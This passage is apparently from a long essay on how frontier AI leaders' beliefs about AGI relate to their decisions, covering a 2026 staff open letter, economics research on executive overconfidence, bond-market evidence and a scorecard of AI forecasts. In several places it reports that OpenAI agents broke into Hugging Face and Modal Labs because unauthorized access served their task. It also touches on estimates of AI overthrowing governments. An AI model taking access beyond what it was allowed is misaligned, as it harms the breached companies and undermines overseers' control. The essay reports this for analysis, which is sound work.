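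Field also asked when we should build AGI, and answers ranged from "never" to as fast as possible. This question is closer to a decision than a probability estimate is, because two people who both say 10% can want opposite things. None of these surveys seems to have asked respondents whether they should help build AGI themselves, the belief that matters most for explaining why people found AI companies.

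### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

No published survey seems to have sampled frontier lab staff at random. The nearest thing is an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number had passed 1,200 the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August.

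The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder points out. They feared that AI systems that do AI research could improve faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

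This caution makes it hard to tell from the letter what its signatories believe. Someone who expects extinction within five years could sign it, as could someone who thinks an emergency brake is a sensible precaution. The 70 signatories who left public comments included both kinds of people. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserved their comments from the first day. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robots at OpenAI, wanted America to keep its lead, while Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power. Swante Scholz of Google feared that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" and so making a catastrophe more likely.

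At least 1,134 people inside these companies took the danger seriously enough to sign the letter, so such worries are not confined to chief executives and their publicists. Because signing was voluntary, the list can't show what share of staff agree. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy, never seen the letter or feared for their jobs. Fear may have mattered, since 267 of the signatories hid their names even though some of their bosses had signed publicly.

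Anthropic's staff provided 533 of the signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62, although Google and Meta each employ far more people than Anthropic. Selection may explain the difference, because people who worry about AI have an obvious reason to prefer working at Anthropic. But Amodei had also signed, so Anthropic's employees could sign without annoying their chief executive, and an email from a colleague may have prompted some of them. Julian Michael and Samuel Bowman, who helped run the 2022 NLP survey while at universities, also signed. By 2026 Michael was working for Meta and Bowman for Anthropic.

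The timing favours another explanation, that employees were responding to the same evidence. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had made OpenAI pause its training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". If the incident moved even Altman, many employees probably signed because of it rather than because of an ideology they already held.

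### The same odds, different decisions

One of the signatories was Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI. In September Coxon resigned and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that got more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone within this decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, The Peak reports. Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

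Coxon and Marks were making claims about what other people believe. They are well placed to know, but they mostly talk to colleagues who chose the same employer, and the NLP survey showed that researchers can badly misjudge their own field.

Coxon and Hubinger seem to have held similar views of the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Estimates of the risk therefore do not determine what people do about it. Hubinger's job is to make AI behave safely, and someone in that job can reasonably think that leaving would make a disaster more likely. Salary and shares are also reasons to stay, and surveys of how likely people think a disaster is cannot separate these motives.

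### Hao's interviews and a study of the AI safety community

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, which helps them tell a conviction from a slogan. Hao has interviewed people in AI on the largest scale. She spent three days in OpenAI's office in 2019 for a magazine profile, after which the company stopped talking to her for about three years. In the author's note to *Empire of AI*, she says she did over 300 interviews with around 260 people. More than 90 of those people were current or former OpenAI employees and executives. About 40 others came from companies such as Microsoft, Anthropic and Google or were close to Altman. Altman and OpenAI did not cooperate with the book.

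Hao's ninety interviewees are a lot for a company that had about 770 employees when the board fired Altman, and proportionally more than most surveys of researchers reach. She did not choose them at random, though, and people who agree to talk to a critical journalist are more likely to be unhappy with their employer or to have strong feelings about its mission. But until 2024 OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their shares, which must have kept some unhappy people quiet. Her interviews are good evidence that fervent belief in AGI existed at OpenAI and that people there argued about it, dividing into what she calls "boomers" and "doomers", but poor evidence of how many employees belonged to either group or did not care.

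Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how such beliefs spread in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe the people who work on AI safety as a community held together by ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, these activities reinforce one another. A student might discover AI risk on a forum, get advice to work on it, cite the community's forecasts as a reason for urgency and win one of its prizes for a paper. Bankman-Fried's fund offered similar prizes for arguments about AI.

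This selection is deliberate. Career advisers look for students who are likely to take AI risk seriously and help them get jobs at labs, think tanks and government agencies. Ahmed and colleagues think that understanding this culture is crucial for evaluating the community's claims about AI. The culture is a reason to be careful about counting the community's members as independent witnesses, since many of them learned the arguments from the same few sources. However, most academic fields, including cancer research, also recruit students, give prizes and cite their own research, so these practices don't show that the community's claims are false.

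### How selection could fill a lab with believers

An invented example shows how strong the effect of selection could be. Suppose 10% of AI researchers believe AGI is near and matters more than anything else, and these believers are nine times as likely as other researchers to join a frontier lab. Half of the lab's staff will then be believers, because the other researchers outnumber them nine to one but are one ninth as likely to join. If believers are also three times as likely as their colleagues to become leaders, they will make up three quarters of the leaders. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, and most researchers outside the lab will still disagree with its leaders.

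The available data fit this picture, but they would also fit if people joined a lab for the salary and came to believe in AGI while working there. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask the same people about AGI before they joined and again some years later. Surveys that measure a belief once can't show that it came before a decision. A founder who tells a researcher in 2026 that AGI matters more than anything may have thought so for 20 years, or may have adopted the idea after raising money for it.

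Public statements let us follow some leaders over time, but what leaders choose to say may change with their audience and interests. In 2023 Altman signed a statement on the risk of extinction and asked the Senate for licensing and outside audits of AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that by 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He may have become less worried, or he may have been just as worried but thought that the new Congress would not listen. We might know which if he had answered an anonymous survey in both years.

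## Statistical studies of executives' beliefs and of market prices

Economists can study what executives believe from what they do with their own money. Most of this research is about the heads of large American companies, and none of it measures belief in AGI, but it includes some of the best tests of whether a chief executive's outlook changes how much risk a company takes. Other economists have used government bond prices to test whether investors in general share the AI leaders' expectations.

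### Executives who hold on to their options

Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price. If a chief executive can buy 100,000 shares at $20 each and the price has risen to $50, using the options and selling the shares would make a profit of $3 million. Waiting might bring in more, but the executive's salary, reputation and other shares already depend on the same company, and executives usually can't sell their options or insure themselves against a fall in the share price. A cautious person would take the money fairly early and invest it elsewhere.

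In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2005) used data on 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. They classified chief executives as overconfident if the executives persistently failed to reduce their personal exposure to company-specific risk. Such executives believe that "under their glorious leadership the stock prices will keep going up", according to an account of the research by Stanford GSB (2005), where Malmendier taught.

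An overconfident executive will overestimate the returns on new projects and think that outsiders undervalue the company, so he will dislike raising money from them. Malmendier and Tate therefore expected overconfident executives to invest too much when their companies had plenty of cash and to cut back when investing would require outside finance. As they expected, investment followed cash flow more closely under overconfident executives than under others.

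Malmendier and Tate (2008) found in *Who makes acquisitions?* that a company's odds of buying another were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. If other executives had a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year, an overconfident one would have a chance of about 15%. The difference was largest when the target was in a different line of business and the buyer didn't need outside money. Shareholders evidently disliked these deals, because the buyer's share price fell by about 0.9% on average when an overconfident executive announced one and by about 0.1% when anyone else did.

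These studies are better evidence of causation than a comparison of AI leaders' spending, because Malmendier and Tate inferred chief executives' beliefs from one kind of decision, keeping stock options, and measured the effect of those beliefs on another, making acquisitions. An executive would have little reason to keep options for years to justify an acquisition, so rationalisation is an unlikely explanation. Selection is harder to rule out, because a board that wants to expand may look for a bold chief executive, and the company might have made the same acquisitions under anyone the board would have chosen.

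The option measure may reflect executives' ability as well as their confidence. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared it with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities and found that those who held their options too long tended to have lower general ability. Less able executives, rather than overconfident ones, might therefore have made some of the bad acquisitions. The link between cash flow and investment remained after Kaplan and colleagues took ability into account, so ability is probably not the whole explanation.

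The measure is hard to apply to AI leaders. Founders usually keep most of their wealth in their companies for years, because shares in a private company are hard to sell or because selling would reduce their voting power. The measure would count nearly all of them as overconfident, as it would most founders in other industries, such as restaurants. It could not be applied to Altman, who said in 2022 that he had never owned shares in OpenAI.

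The theory also predicts that overconfident executives will avoid outside money, but OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly sold shares to outsiders. They may have had no choice, since neither could have paid for frontier models from its own income. In a review of the research, Malmendier and Tate (2015) warned against simply equating hubris with investing too much, because the effect depends on where the money comes from.

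### Overconfidence and innovation

Research and development is more like building AI than acquisitions are. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, Galasso and Simcoe (2010) started from the idea that executives innovate partly to prove their ability. A failed project damages an executive's reputation, so executives who underestimate the chance of failure will attempt more innovative projects. They tested this on 627 chief executives at 290 large American companies, mostly in manufacturing and technology.

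Overconfident executives spent about 15% more on research and development, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*. Their companies also obtained 25% to 35% more patents, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. The effect was larger in more competitive industries, and these executives were more likely to take their companies in a new technological direction. Both findings are relevant to frontier AI, where competition is fierce and companies are trying new things.

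Galasso and Simcoe also compared the same company under different chief executives, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between companies. This is a good method, but boards may still hire confident people when they want to try something new. The study again covered 1980 to 1994 and used data supplied by Malmendier, so it isn't fully independent of the work on acquisitions.

In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012) studied a later period, 1993 to 2003, and also found that overconfident executives chose riskier projects and obtained more patents. Their companies got more innovation out of each dollar of research spending and had more volatile share prices. But in an earlier version, Hirshleifer and colleagues reported that overconfident executives were better innovators only in industries where innovation was already common. They found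 no sign that overconfident executives' companies had lower sales or profits. Overconfidence may therefore be good for shareholders in some industries, perhaps because it offsets most executives' reluctance to risk their reputations.

These results make it plausible that an unusually confident leader would build more and accept worse odds than another leader in the same job. The studies concern executives' confidence in their own companies, which is closer to the belief that "we" should build AGI than to a forecast of when it will arrive. The losses they consider, such as money spent on a patent that nobody cites, fall on executives and shareholders. None of the studies measured danger to the public.

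The effect of a chief executive's overconfidence can depend on the board. Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023), in *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?*, found that overconfident chief executives produced the most breakthrough innovations when their boards had both expertise and power. They produced fewer under a powerful board without expertise than under a board with neither. The heads of frontier labs often have weak boards. Musk and Zuckerberg can outvote other shareholders, and Altman returned five days after OpenAI's board removed him.

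That short interruption also shows why the best of these methods is hard to use on AI companies. It requires comparing the same company under different leaders, and most frontier labs are still run by their founders. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of whether executives who expect AGI spend more than those who don't.

### Religious counties and political donations

Hilary and Hui (2009), in *Does Religion Matter in Corporate Decision Making in America?*, found that companies based in more religious American counties took less risk. Their share prices and profits were steadier, and they invested less and grew more slowly. If belief in AGI works like a religion and leads people to gamble, we might expect religious people to take more risks instead.

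Hilary and Hui's result is a reason not to assume that faith makes people reckless, but it has little to do with Silicon Valley. They measured how religious a county was, not what the chief executive believed, and religious counties differ from others in many ways. The religions were also conventional ones, which mostly don't teach that salvation depends on believers building a technology before their competitors do. A functional definition of religion covers both churchgoing and the pursuit of AGI, and the study suggests that this category is too broad to predict how much risk people take.

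Hilary and Hui also found that chief executives who changed jobs tended to move to places about as religious as the ones they had left. This looks like selection, in which executives and companies with similar attitudes choose each other.

Executives' politics provide a closer comparison with ideology. Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, classified 249 chief executives as liberal or conservative by their political donations in the ten years before they got the job. Companies led by liberal executives did more on social responsibility, which includes the treatment of employees and the environment. The link was stronger for executives who had more power within their companies.

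Chin and colleagues measured executives' beliefs before the decisions, so the executives could not have adopted them to justify what they later did as chief executives. They also found that conservative executives supported social responsibility when their companies could afford it, while liberal ones kept supporting it after a bad year. We would expect this if their beliefs affected their decisions. A board might still choose a liberal chief executive because it already wants a more responsible company, but it would then have less reason to keep paying for social responsibility when money was short.

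This study applies to AI leaders better than the other management studies do, because it is about convictions rather than confidence, and because founders who control their companies have more power than most of the executives it covers. But social responsibility costs a large company only a small part of its budget, and an executive who keeps a recycling programme going through a bad year might not stake the whole company on a belief.

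### The interest rate that belief in AGI implies

The management studies ask whether an executive's beliefs matter. Market prices can help with a different question, whether the people who supply capital share the AI leaders' beliefs. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. A simple version of the theory is:

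real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to unequal consumption over time × growth) + yearly extinction risk

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it a year from now. The middle term reflects that people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save. The more they dislike being poor now and rich later, the more they want to spend or borrow today, and the more interest a borrower must offer them to lend. Extinction risk has a similar effect, because people have less reason to save for a year they may not live to see.

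Suppose impatience is 1%, aversion to unequal consumption is 1 and the economy grows by 2% a year. With no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 1 + (1 × 2) = 3%. Some researchers think advanced AI could raise growth to 30%, and the rate would then be 1 + (1 × 30) = 31%. In Chow and colleagues' data, which cover the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, real rates had never been above 5%.

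Investors' hopes about AI are much easier to detect with the formula than their fears. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, so if every investor agreed with that figure, the interest rate would rise only from 3% to 4%. That rise would be hard to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary change in government borrowing.

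Chow and colleagues then allowed for uncertainty. In their model, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, has an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% and a 15% chance of causing extinction. They calculated how much different forecasts would add to the interest rate on a 30-year loan:

| If investors thought transformative AI had | The 30-year real rate would rise by |
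|---|---|
| A 10% chance of arriving by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| A 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| A 45% chance by 2043 | About 3 points |
| A 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| A 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. A year earlier, Britain had sold a 50-year bond at a real rate of minus 2.4%, which meant buyers accepted a loss after inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. Either the AI leaders or the market was wrong about the timing. Chow and colleagues estimated that if the market was wrong, traders could make about $1 trillion by betting against American government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

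Rates have risen since then. On 31 March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. That is 1.15 points more than at the end of 2022, almost exactly the rise the model predicts if investors went from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance by 2043. The rate is still far below what AI leaders' forecasts imply. Halperin contrasted the market with people in San Francisco, who were moving tens of billions of dollars and building organisations because they believed something like another industrial revolution would happen soon.

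Even an ordinary boom can push interest rates up. Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot, notes that real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, and that they started significantly higher than today's. Halperin thinks a similar boom could well happen again. He adds that even 5% growth, which would be faster than in the late 1990s and would astound him, would be hard to detect from interest rates. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but poor evidence that they expect AI to disappoint.

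### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

If investors gradually came to share the AI leaders' views, interest rates should have risen when AI news arrived. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested this by adding up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate over the three days around each major AI release. The natural rate is the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, and it has risen by about one percentage point since 2020.

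On those days, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the overall rise and Federal Reserve news for none, so Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. The result makes it harder to attribute the higher rates of 2026 to growing belief in AGI, though investors might also change their minds about AI on other days, such as when companies report earnings.

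Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that yields on American government bonds, the returns buyers get by holding the bonds until they mature, fall around releases of AI models. Their July 2026 update examined 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

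Andrews and Farboodi tested whether yields could have moved this much by chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how often yields moved as much. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they put the probability of a chance movement that large at about 4% for the 15 trading days on either side of a release. For 30 trading days on either side, it was about 13%, which most economists would not consider statistically significant.

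They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer around 17 of the 30 release dates and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around those 17 dates, where the equivalent probabilities were under 1% and 4%. Yields did not rise after the other 13 releases, though forecasters may still have learned something encouraging from them.

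The pattern has held up fairly well. Andrews and Farboodi first reported the fall in an earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), and the effect of the good-news releases of 2025 was in the same direction as in previous years. Leaving out any single date changes the result little, but leaving out certain pairs of dates makes it statistically insignificant.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. This is reasonable if it means that AI news affects how investors value assets unrelated to AI. But interest rates fell on good news about AI, while the simple formula predicts that they should rise, whether the news makes people more hopeful or more frightened.

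Taken literally, the fall means that each release reduced expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Across 30 releases, expected growth would have dropped by almost 1.5 points, most of the economy's normal growth. Such pessimism among investors seems implausible when AI was improving so quickly, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

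A change in the fear of extinction can't fully explain how bond prices moved around the releases. Such a change should affect the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds that mature on the same day in the same proportion, because both would be worthless if everyone were dead. But their relative prices shifted, at least for bonds that mature in nine years or more.

### Who gains from AI, and who buys bonds

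One explanation for a fall in bond yields is that investors expect AI to make some people much richer than others. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. The gains go largely to shareholders. Other people expect their wages to suffer, so they save more and buy safe bonds. If Maresca is right, a fall in yields could mean that investors believe in AGI and expect most workers to lose from it.

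Some evidence fits this account. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren compared releases of closed models, which only their owners can run, with releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi report that yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. Open models probably spread the gains more widely, so fewer people would need to protect themselves by saving.

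However, Maresca had earlier built a model with nearly the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for a share of the future income from AI, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Because the result depends on who the model assumes will own the AI, we can't infer what investors believe from interest rates alone.

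Howard Kung and two colleagues suggest another explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which is that faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return on it. If so, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found that its price hardly moved.

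Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that "economic growth" may mean either more of what people already buy or new things to buy. Someone who expects to own ten cars in 2040 has little reason to save today, but someone who expects to be able to buy another 20 healthy years of life in 2040 has an excellent reason to. Several AI leaders promise this kind of medical progress, so if investors believed them, rates might not rise.

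Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) accept this exception and add others in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Rates might not rise, for example, if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, or if AI makes the future much more uncertain. They respond with data, including forecasts for 89 countries, which show that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. They also cite research on people who learn that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life. Those who find out early are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, presumably because they have less time to benefit from a degree. This evidence supports the theory for ordinary growth and ordinary deaths, but there are no data on growth of 30%.

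### Why believers may not move the market

Prices reflect a belief only if enough people with money act on it, and few traders could bet on rising interest rates on a large scale. The bet might take ten years to pay off. A fund of long-term, inflation-protected government bonds loses about 20% of its value when rates rise by one point and gains about as much when they fall by one, so someone betting against the fund would lose about 20% if rates fell by a point before they rose. Borrowing to enlarge the bet would multiply the loss, as it did for Aschenbrenner with shares.

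A bet on extinction is worse, because the winner would not be alive to collect. Chow and colleagues answer that the market would probably react before extinction, unless AI killed everyone overnight. They add that believers who don't want to bet could borrow at today's low rates and spend the money now. At least one believer, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, has said publicly that he acted on the argument by betting against 30-year government bonds. But the bonds Chow and colleagues discuss were worth about $17 trillion, and many of the buyers are pension funds and insurers that need safe income for decades, whatever they think of AGI.

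Borrowing by AI companies also complicates the test. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that Meta and other companies were borrowing so much to build data centres that they were probably already pushing rates up. A higher rate might reflect how much a few companies want to build rather than what everyone else expects. In that case, even 2.75% would exaggerate how widely investors share the AI leaders' beliefs.

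Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who raised his estimate of the natural rate modestly because of higher productivity. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold prices down, which would allow lower rates.

The bond market suggests that the most dramatic forecasts by Altman, Amodei and Musk are unusual among people with money to invest. Selection would predict this, because people with unusual forecasts are the ones who would found a frontier lab on them, but a founder who was simply better informed than the market would also have unusual forecasts. Nor can the bond market reveal what drives an individual founder. All three could be certain that AGI will arrive next year without noticeably moving the 30-year rate, because the rate depends on millions of other people.

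## Which of the beliefs have been borne out

AI leaders whose forecasts differed from the bond market's may have known more than most investors did, and by late 2026 enough of the predicted dates had passed to check whether they had. The results also help explain the leaders' decisions. Failed predictions are more informative here than successful ones, because a leader who follows the evidence and one who believes regardless of it will act alike as long as their predictions come true.

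### Dated predictions and their results

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) checks well-known predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had a verdict. Only one of the five had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so a poor score is not surprising. The table includes some of these predictions along with others.

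| Who, and when | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI around 2029 | Not yet due |
| Legg, 2009 | AGI most likely in 2025, on average in 2028 | No agreed AGI in 2025; 2028 not yet due |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Missed |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by the end of 2025 | Missed |
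| Altman, 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, 2025 | Systems that work out new insights in 2026 | Came true, at least in mathematics |
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | Happened in September 2026 |

Some of the misses were small. Amodei's prediction was about right for Anthropic, where AI had reached 90% by January 2026, but too early for other companies.

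Sceptics underestimated AI progress by more than company leaders overestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting world events, expected AI to advance much too slowly. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Todd co-founded a careers charity in the effective altruism movement and might be expected to favour the believers, but he also reports underestimating progress himself. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems, by the end of 2026, and it had solved 94% by September.

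The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reached a similar conclusion from 38 questions in an earlier tournament, where superforecasters again underestimated AI the most. But forecasts for a single year can be very accurate. In a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

### The bet on scaling

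The belief that more computing power would keep producing better AI did the most to justify the labs' spending. Most researchers in the 2022 language-processing survey doubted that scaling could solve every important problem in their field. Some critics argued that language models had no internal model of the world and could not reason about causes. Others expected good training text to run out, which Sarma and colleagues say could happen between 2026 and 2032.

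The labs' bet on computing power has paid off so far, though larger models account for only part of the progress. Todd lists three other sources: reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them work as agents. All three also use more computing power, so the labs were right that they would need it, even where they had not foreseen how they would use it.

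Progress was steadier than the boldest believers expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought it a serious possibility that by August 2025 AI would complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours half the time, but it did not. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump. Even so, the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically.

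### What the mathematics shows

In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), he worked it out with Claude in about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it passed the check.

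Critics who thought language models could only rearrange familiar text did not expect this, though they may still be partly right about how the models work. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) attributes the models' success to great persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, so rearranging what people already know can evidently achieve more than the critics thought.

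Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that companies mostly need AI research to answer narrow questions, such as which change makes training cheaper, so AI might speed up its own development without inventing a new branch of mathematics.

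AI's record is less clear where no computer can check the answer. In November a physicist on OpenAI's reasoning team used GPT-6 Astra to propose a quantum theory of gravity, and other physicists are still disputing the theory. Ordinary physical work is even harder for AI. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, does not expect AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed until 2027.

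Whether all this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Huang said that AGI had arrived and Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. If AI had met the economic standard in OpenAI's charter, we would expect a much larger effect on employment than anyone has found.

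Legg's forecast has held up best. He now gives a 50 percent chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expected full AGI, which would match humanity's greatest achievements, three to six years later. On 25 November 2026 he moved his forecast earlier, VentureBeat reports. He has kept close to the same date for 17 years, but aiming only for minimal AGI makes that date easier to meet. If he meant full AGI in 2009, his forecast had slipped by a few years before this latest change.

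### 2027 or 2040

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Its members now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping.

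Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of extreme superintelligence within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about what happens once AI does the research. Kokotajlo expects better AI to find better methods, which would produce still better AI. Erdil doubts that this cycle could run for long on a fixed stock of computers and data, because even an AI with brilliant ideas would have to wait for computer time to test them.

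Nobody has seen such a cycle run to its end, so the record of past forecasts can't settle this disagreement, but it does show that the leaders' short timelines were not absurd. By 2026 some independent forecasters had timelines as short as Amodei's, and Erdil, a relative sceptic, gave superintelligence within three years a chance high enough to take seriously.

### Cures, abundance and loss of control

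The promises are much further from being fulfilled than the forecasts. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, can predict the shapes of proteins. This is a valuable research tool, but it is a long way from defeating most diseases. Amodei's prediction has not yet failed, since it covers the first five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. But progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how quickly medicine will follow, because a computer can check a proof, while a new drug has to go through years of trials in patients.

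There is more evidence about the economic beliefs. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, more than the $90 billion superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. Todd finds that AI has had no large effect on economic growth or employment, but most forecasters had not expected one by now. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity took decades to raise productivity.

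Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that most American economic growth late in 2025 came from spending on AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to growth even if nobody finds a use for it, so his estimate is better evidence that people believe in abundance than that abundance has arrived.

Reports from people who use AI can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, yet thought the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a reason to trust measurements over impressions when a lab describes how much AI has sped up its work.

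As for the threat, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took unauthorized access because it helped with their task. Instrumental convergence predicts this, and AI safety researchers had long warned about it. But OpenAI was able to shut the agents down.

Predictions of catastrophe mostly concern systems much stronger than today's. Paul Christiano, the researcher who bet against government bonds, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He also puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if companies go as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Nobody can check these numbers against past cases. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence against them, because even if the chance of extinction by 2026 had been 10%, humanity would still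 have had a 90% chance of surviving.

### What an accurate forecast cannot show

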